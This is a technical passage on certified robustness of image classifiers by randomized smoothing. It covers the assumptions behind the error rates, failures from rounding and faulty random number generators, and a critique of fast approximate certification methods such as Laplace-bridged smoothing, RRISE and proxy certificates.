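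In a simulation with 100 components, SegCertify certified a smaller share of them as the base classifier made more errors. The simulation settings suggest that the second batch caused this, although Fischer and colleagues attribute it mainly to wrong guesses in the first. The classifier was right on each ordinary component in at least 90% of runs, so a wrong majority among 100 first-batch votes was practically impossible. Under Bonferroni, however, a component needed at least 93 of 100 second-batch votes to be certified, which happens only about 21% of the time when each vote has a 0.9 probability of being correct. Increasing both batches to 1,000 samples solved the problem.

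The guarantee covers all pixels of one image, but not all images of a test set.

### Reusing a certificate after the network changes

Engineers often compress a trained network before deployment by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantization) or deleting small weights (pruning). The original network's certificates do not apply to the compressed one. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) avoids certifying the compressed network from scratch by estimating how often the two networks disagree.

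Let L be the stored lower bound, with error rate α, on the probability that the original network returns the candidate class for a noisy copy of some image. Let ζ be a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, with error rate α_ζ, on the probability that the original and new networks return different classes for a noisy copy. The new network returns the candidate class whenever the original does and the two agree, so its probability for that class is at least L − ζ. If L − ζ exceeds one half, this gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(L − ζ).

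Both bounds must hold, so by the union bound the total error rate is at most α + α_ζ. The union bound does not require independence, so the program can reuse the same noisy copies. It stores the random seeds and the old network's answers, recreates the copies, and runs only the new network on them, which halves the computation needed to estimate ζ.

The method needs fewer samples because a probability near 0 is easier to estimate than one near ½. Ugare and colleagues calculate that the same precision requires 41,500 samples at a true probability of 0.05 and 216,900 at 0.5. With 1,000 samples per image, the average ζ after quantization to 8-bit numbers was 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. Much of each average is due to the sample size, since even 1,000 samples without any disagreement give a bound of 0.0069 at an error rate of 0.001. The ImageNet average is below that bound, so it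 must have been calculated with a higher error rate.

Subtracting ζ reduces the radius only slightly when L is moderate. With L = 0.95 and ζ = 0.009, the radius drops from 1.64σ to 1.56σ, while certifying the new network from scratch with 1,000 runs and a 95% vote share gives only 1.45σ at a total error rate of 0.002. When L is close to 1, certifying from scratch gives the larger radius. With L = 0.9999, the same ζ lowers the radius from 3.72σ to 2.36σ, while 1,000 unanimous votes from the new network give 2.50σ. Ugare and colleagues therefore sample the new network directly when L is above a cutoff of 0.99 or 0.995.

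The paper claims an error rate of α + α_ζ for the whole procedure, but proves it separately for each side of the cutoff. The side depends on the same noise draws that determine ζ, so the separate proofs do not fully establish the claimed rate for the whole procedure. A union bound over both sides still gives an error rate of at most α + 2α_ζ, which is 0.003 instead of 0.002 at the paper's settings.

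For a quantized CIFAR-10 network, the incremental method took 0.71 hours to reach an average certified radius that took 2.91 hours from scratch, a 4.1-fold speedup. On ImageNet the speedup was smaller, from 27.82 hours to 22.45. These times exclude certifying the original network, so the method saves time only if that has already been done. Heavier pruning makes the original and pruned networks disagree more often, and with 20% of the weights pruned, the incremental method was slower than certifying from scratch in some ImageNet settings. Certifying from scratch is also better once the sample budget for the new network exceeds about 70% of the original sample size.

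### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels rather than one label, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is also called coverage, but it is taken over random images and calibration data, unlike the coverage of a confidence bound for one image. The guarantee requires calibration images and new images to come from the same source, so an attack on the new images invalidates it.

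Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, restore the guarantee with yes-or-no votes. Their method starts from any score that measures how well a label fits an image. On unaltered images, with 999 calibration images and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Fix a share p, such as 0.9.
2. Find the highest score threshold at which at least 900 calibration images pass, where an image passes if its true label reaches the threshold on a share p or more of its noisy copies.
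3. For a new image, include every label that passes the same test.

An attack of length r cannot lower a probability of p below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), by the formula for the worst base classifier. To allow for the attack, we replace p in step 3 with this smaller value. For p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the required share drops from 0.90 to 0.78. The calculation depends only on p, σ and r, so one certificate works for every image, whereas earlier methods computed at least one for each calibration or test image.

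Sampling errors do not affect the guarantee on unaltered images, because shares estimated in the same way for calibration and new images are comparable. However, the certificate concerns true probabilities, so the robust version needs confidence bounds. If these bounds fail with total probability at most β, the union bound lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 90% − β.

Unlike CERTIFY, which uses a lower bound, this method leaves out a label only if an upper bound on its probability is below the required share. With a required share of 0.78 and an error rate of 0.001 for the bound, a label can be left out if it gets at most about 77% of the votes with 10,000 samples, but at most about two thirds with 150. Too few samples therefore lead to larger sets instead of abstentions.

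Earlier methods averaged the scores themselves, so they could not use Clopper-Pearson bounds. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that such methods typically need about 10,000 samples per image to keep the sets acceptably small, while theirs needs about 150 on CIFAR-10. The saving is smaller against the best earlier method, whose sets grow markedly only below about 2,000 samples.

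## Assumptions behind the error rate, and substitutes that change its meaning

CERTIFY's error rate α holds only under certain assumptions about the noise, the classifier and the user. A program that violates them still prints a class and a radius, without warning that α no longer applies. Several methods published in 2026 replace most of the noisy runs with an approximation, which changes what the error rate means.

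### What the proofs require

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The noise draws for an image are independent. Otherwise the vote count is not binomial, and the Clopper-Pearson bound can be far too high. If a faulty program used one noise vector for all 100,000 runs, every vote would agree and the bound would be 0.99993, whatever p_A is.
- Each draw has the stated normal distribution. Otherwise the bound may be correct for the noise that the program actually adds, but the radius theorem does not apply, because it compares two Gaussians of width σ.
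- The base classifier does not change between runs. Otherwise there is no single probability p to bound. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a classifier that returns one class in its first million calls and another class from then on. CERTIFY would finish early and certify a class that the classifier later stops returning.
- The user fixes the candidate class, n, σ and α before seeing the votes that enter the bound. The coverage proof uses these settings to work out which counts would give a bound above p, and limits their total probability to α. If the settings depend on the votes, as with repeated looks at a growing sample, this limit fails.

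Some departures from these assumptions are harmless. The base classifier can be random, as long as it uses fresh randomness in each run. *RRISE* clips noisy pixel values to [0, 1] in its experiments, so they are no longer normally distributed. The theorem still applies because clipping is a fixed operation on the noisy image, so we can treat it as the first step of f.

Reusing the same noise for different images also leaves each certificate valid, because the draws for any one image are still independent. It breaks only the independence between images, which the test-set correction needs. Reuse is more dangerous in a deployed system, because an attacker who knows which noise vectors PREDICT will use can search for an altered image that f misclassifies with those vectors. PREDICT's guarantee requires the attacker to choose the image before the system draws the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues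 therefore assume fresh noise for every query, unknown to the attacker.

### Rounding errors

Computers store pixel values as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so a program must round the sum of a pixel value and its noise. After rounding, some numbers cannot result from adding noise to a given pixel value. A classifier can use these missing numbers to recognise which image a noisy copy came from.

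The simplest example from Voráček and Hein uses a one-pixel image of brightness a = 210/255 and noise with σ = 0.5. The base classifier subtracts a from its input and adds it back. It returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the original input, and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return class 1. In floating-point arithmetic, nearly all noisy copies of a pass the check, but only 46% of noisy copies of a black pixel do. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at a and class 0 at the black pixel, which is 0.82 away. Nevertheless, with 100,000 samples, the Clopper-Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, and even Hoeffding's looser bound certifies 1.26.

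The radius theorem fails here because it assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap as much as two Gaussians do. The bound on the probability at a is correct, so more samples or a smaller α would not help.

In images with many pixels, the overlap can almost disappear. For σ = 1 and any pixel value of at least 5/255, Voráček and Hein found another value at most 2/255 away that could have produced fewer than 99% of the same noisy values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If half of them are at least 5/255, an attacker can choose an altered image for which the probability that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the altered image is below 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about one in five million.

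Voráček and Hein extended their check to all 3,072 values and raised 512 random values of each test image by 1/255, which moved the image by a distance of less than 0.09. The probability of the original class fell from almost 1 to 0.2 or less, although the certified radius was 3.81. They also built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that has 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, even though every one of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to get false certificates on a known test set and normal behaviour elsewhere.

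The standard and repaired procedures gave very similar certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested, so accidental failures of this kind seem rare, although a few tests cannot rule them out. The repair works for inputs with a fixed set of possible values, such as digital images. It assumes only a source of fair coin flips and takes essentially the same time as standard smoothing.

Rounding can also make the radius itself too large. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is the distance to the boundary, but the computed value can slightly exceed it. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) move an image towards the boundary by the computed radius, then search many neighbouring floating-point values for one that changes the answer without exceeding that radius. This would never work if the certificates were sound, but it succeeded in more than half of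 the attempts on random linear classifiers, in up to 23% on a linear classifier for handwritten digits, and in up to 15% on a neural network with a radius from a verification program. For these rates, the length of each attack was computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When a guaranteed upper limit on the length was used instead, the rates were lower but not zero.

Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic as a fix. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. Subtracting a small constant from the radius is not reliable, because the error depends on the number of pixels and operations. In some cases they still found successful attacks within the radius after reducing it by 0.1.

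Their experiments concern deterministic certificates, but a careful implementation of CERTIFY should also round σΦ⁻¹(L(k)) down. Rounding down alone would not prevent the false certificates that Voráček and Hein describe, because that error arises earlier, when the program adds noise to the pixels.

### Faulty random number generators

Programs usually produce noise with a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed calculation whose output looks random. If the generator is faulty, the noise might have a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of the requested 0.5. For a linear two-class classifier whose boundary is 0.5 from the image, the true p_A at σ = 0.5 is Φ(1), or 0.84, and the correct radius is 0.5. With the weaker noise, f returns the top class with probability Φ(1.25), or 0.89. CERTIFY multiplies 1.25 by the stated σ and reports a radius of up to 0.625, so an attacker can cross the boundary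 within that radius.

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that an attacker who can influence the random number generator can exploit smoothing. It presents two attacks, and the more covert one makes only a small change deep inside the generator. NIST's standard randomness tests, run with default settings, did not detect the attacks. The paper concludes that current randomness standards are insufficient for machine learning. The repair by Voráček and Hein would not help, because it also needs fair random bits. An auditor who does not trust the certifying company should therefore supply the random numbers as well as check the code.

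### A separate noise level for each input

Some researchers choose σ separately for each image, since an image far from any boundary can tolerate more noise and may then receive a larger radius. Each fixed σ defines one smoothed classifier g, and CERTIFY guarantees that this g gives the same answer at x and x + δ. If the system picks a new σ for x + δ, it uses a different smoothed classifier there, which the certificate for x does not cover.

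For example, suppose an image has a single pixel and f returns "fox" for values between −1 and 1 and "dog" otherwise. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, the probability of "fox" is 0.954 and the certified radius is 0.85. If the rule selects σ = 2 at x = 0.1, the probability of "fox" is only 0.38, and the system returns "dog". The answer changes well inside that radius, even though both probabilities are exact.

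The radius theorem does not allow for even a small change in σ when images are large. Noisy copies of an image with 150,528 values lie about 388σ from it, and this distance varies by only about 0.7σ from copy to copy. Raising σ by 1% increases the typical distance by 3.9σ. A base classifier could then distinguish copies made with the old and new σ with more than 99% accuracy, and give different outputs for each.

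A system could avoid the problem by storing σ with the original image and reusing that σ for every altered copy, but it usually receives only the copy. Choosing one σ for all images in advance is simpler.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid noisy runs by calculating the approximate effect of noise from the unaltered image:

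1. Approximate all layers of the network except the last by a linear function near x. The class scores under noise are then roughly normal, with a spread that depends on σ and the network's derivatives.
2. Convert this normal distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of class probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion formula is known as the Laplace bridge.
3. Draw 100,000 lists and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
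4. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound from this count and convert it to a radius as usual.

Drawing a list takes much less time than running a network. The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, it fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds for one network, a 494-fold speedup. Lin and colleagues argue that robots and vehicles need certificates at the point of use, where tens of thousands of noisy runs are impractical. Their method also works on networks trained without noise, which ordinary smoothing handles badly.

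The 99.9% probability here is over the Dirichlet draws. The final bound is valid for the share of lists in which the predicted class leads, but the method neither limits how far this share can be from p_A nor subtracts anything for approximation error. The linear approximation assumes small noise, yet for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 the noise vector has a typical length of 28. A theorem in the paper limits the error of the Dirichlet conversion when the scores vary little, but not the error of the linear approximation. The theorem's proof also chooses the Dirichlet parameters to match a mean and a covariance, whereas the algorithm uses a different formula.

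The reported results suggest that the bound is often wrong. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and a network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certifies 8.4% of images with the correct label at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0. Laplace-bridged smoothing certifies 85.4% and 75.2% at the same radii. A radius of 1.0 at this noise level requires p_A to be at least 0.977. With 100,000 noisy runs, ordinary smoothing would have certified nearly every image that meets this requirement, but it certified none. If both methods used the same network, as the descriptions indicate, the Laplace-bridged method's supposed lower bound exceeds p_A for about three quarters of the images. Lin and colleagues' comparison therefore contradicts their claims that the higher figures show stronger robustness and that the method preserves formal guarantees.

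### A surrogate calibrated on other images

*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict how f would vote under noise. It runs f on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and stores the vote shares. The surrogate starts as a copy of f and learns to reproduce these shares from the unaltered image. For a new image, a single run of the surrogate returns a class and an estimate q of that class's probability under noise.

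Because q may be too high, the method subtracts a safety margin δ from it (δ here is a number, not a change to the image). To choose δ, the method computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound at error rate β for each of M calibration images not used to train the surrogate, and records how much q exceeds each bound. The margin is roughly the 1 − γ quantile of these excesses. For a new image, the radius formula uses q − δ instead of L(k).

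The proof uses a hypothetical run of the same sampling on the new image, which would give a Clopper-Pearson bound that is valid with probability at least 1 − β. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its excess is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so the excess is at most δ with probability at least 1 − γ. By the union bound, q − δ is at most p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ. If q − δ is also above one half, the surrogate's class is the one g returns.

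This probability is taken over the new image, the calibration images and their noise. Once the surrogate and δ are fixed, q − δ is a fixed number for each image, so for any given image it is either always valid or always too high.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate certified 70.26% of images with the correct label at radius 0, while 10,000 noisy runs per image certified 70.88%. The largest gap across four datasets was 0.84 percentage points. Preparing the CIFAR-10 surrogate takes about 500 million runs, so it reduces the total number of runs only after about 50,000 new images, or after about 180,000 to 210,000 compared with methods that adapt the sample size.

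These results use β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249, so the total error rate is 25%. The comparison with ordinary sampling uses the same rate, which is far above the usual 0.1%. If all the permitted errors fell on certified images, between a quarter and a third of the CIFAR-10 certificates could rely on bounds that are too high. Setting β and γ both to 0.0005 would in principle reach 0.1%, but it would require at least 1,999 calibration images, and the CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000. With 1,999 images, δ would be the largest excess among them.

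### Proxy certificates

A proxy certificate is the single-run check that Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate with full certificates on a few hundred images. It approves an image if f's score for the predicted class on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold λ. An approval is false if an attacker has changed the prediction. Only images without a full certificate can lead to false approvals, so λ must be high enough that the check rarely approves such images.

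The limit during calibration is stricter than the target, to allow for an attack of length r. For a target of 5%, it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5. With 500 calibration images, the check may then approve at most 12 that lack a certificate. The false-approval rate, averaged over future images, calibration sets and noise, is guaranteed to be at most 5% for any attack of length up to r. For a particular calibration set it can be higher, and it was 5.79% in one experiment.

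At r = 0.14 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70.1% of images, while the check alone approved 56.1%, with a false-approval rate of 2.3%. The check needs one run instead of 1,950, but the system still uses 50 runs to choose the label, so the full speedup is 39-fold. In a second variant, images that fail the check go through full certification, which raised the share accepted to 72.4% but cut the speedup to 2.4-fold.

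The approach is weaker at larger radii. At r = 0.5, the check approved 29.0% of images, against 54.7% for ordinary smoothing. At r = 0.75, the calibration limit is 0.08%, and meeting it takes about 1,200 calibration images even if the check makes no mistakes on them. Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500, so they report no result for the basic method at that radius. A variant reaches r = 0.75 by drawing 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image and computing a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on that image's approval probability. With a larger network, the variant approved 38.9% of images at this radius, compared with 59.8% for ordinary smoothing.

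### 99.9% for each input and 99.9% on average

If CERTIFY runs at α = 0.001 on 10,000 different images, the probability of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each image. A marginal guarantee of 99.9%, which holds on average over inputs, also allows a method that always fails on 10 of the images and never on the other 9,990. The expected number of errors is at most 10 in both cases.

The difference matters if some kinds of image are harder than others. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up 0.1% of the validation set, so a method could fail on every image of one class and still meet an average guarantee of 99.9%. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed its limit for rare classes and in some regions of the data.

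They argue that an average guarantee is nevertheless enough for many purposes, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding which inputs need a full certificate. Because most inputs are not attacks, spending thousands of runs on each is wasteful. *RRISE* makes a similar case for real-time systems, where taking minutes to certify each image is too slow. An average guarantee also limits how widespread severe failures can be. If the average failure rate is 0.1%, at most 1% of images can have a failure rate of 10% or more.

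This argument fails when an attacker chooses which images to submit. An attacker who finds one of the 10 bad images can submit it repeatedly, and the method fails every time. Against CERTIFY with fresh noise, a thousand submissions of any image produce at most one false certificate on average. An attacker with a copy of the surrogate and f can search for a bad image by comparing their outputs offline, and at a failure rate of 0.1% would need to examine about a thousand images.

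The two methods with calibrated guarantees also differ in which attacks they cover. The proxy certificate covers attacks that alter an image by up to r, provided the original image is typical. *RRISE*'s guarantee applies only to images from the same source as the calibration set. An altered image does not come from that source, and the surrogate is an ordinary network, so a small change may cause it to return the wrong class with a high q. The true radius of g around the original image does not prevent this, because the system returns the surrogate's answer, not g's.

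Fully certifying the rejected images does not remove false approvals, because images that pass the check are never fully certified. If attacks are expected, the system could instead discard the images that fail the check and run CERTIFY, with fresh noise, on those that pass. Every certificate would then have CERTIFY's error rate for that image. At r = 0.14 on ImageNet, this would take about 1,150 runs per image instead of 2,000, and the system would certify at most 56% of images instead of 70%.
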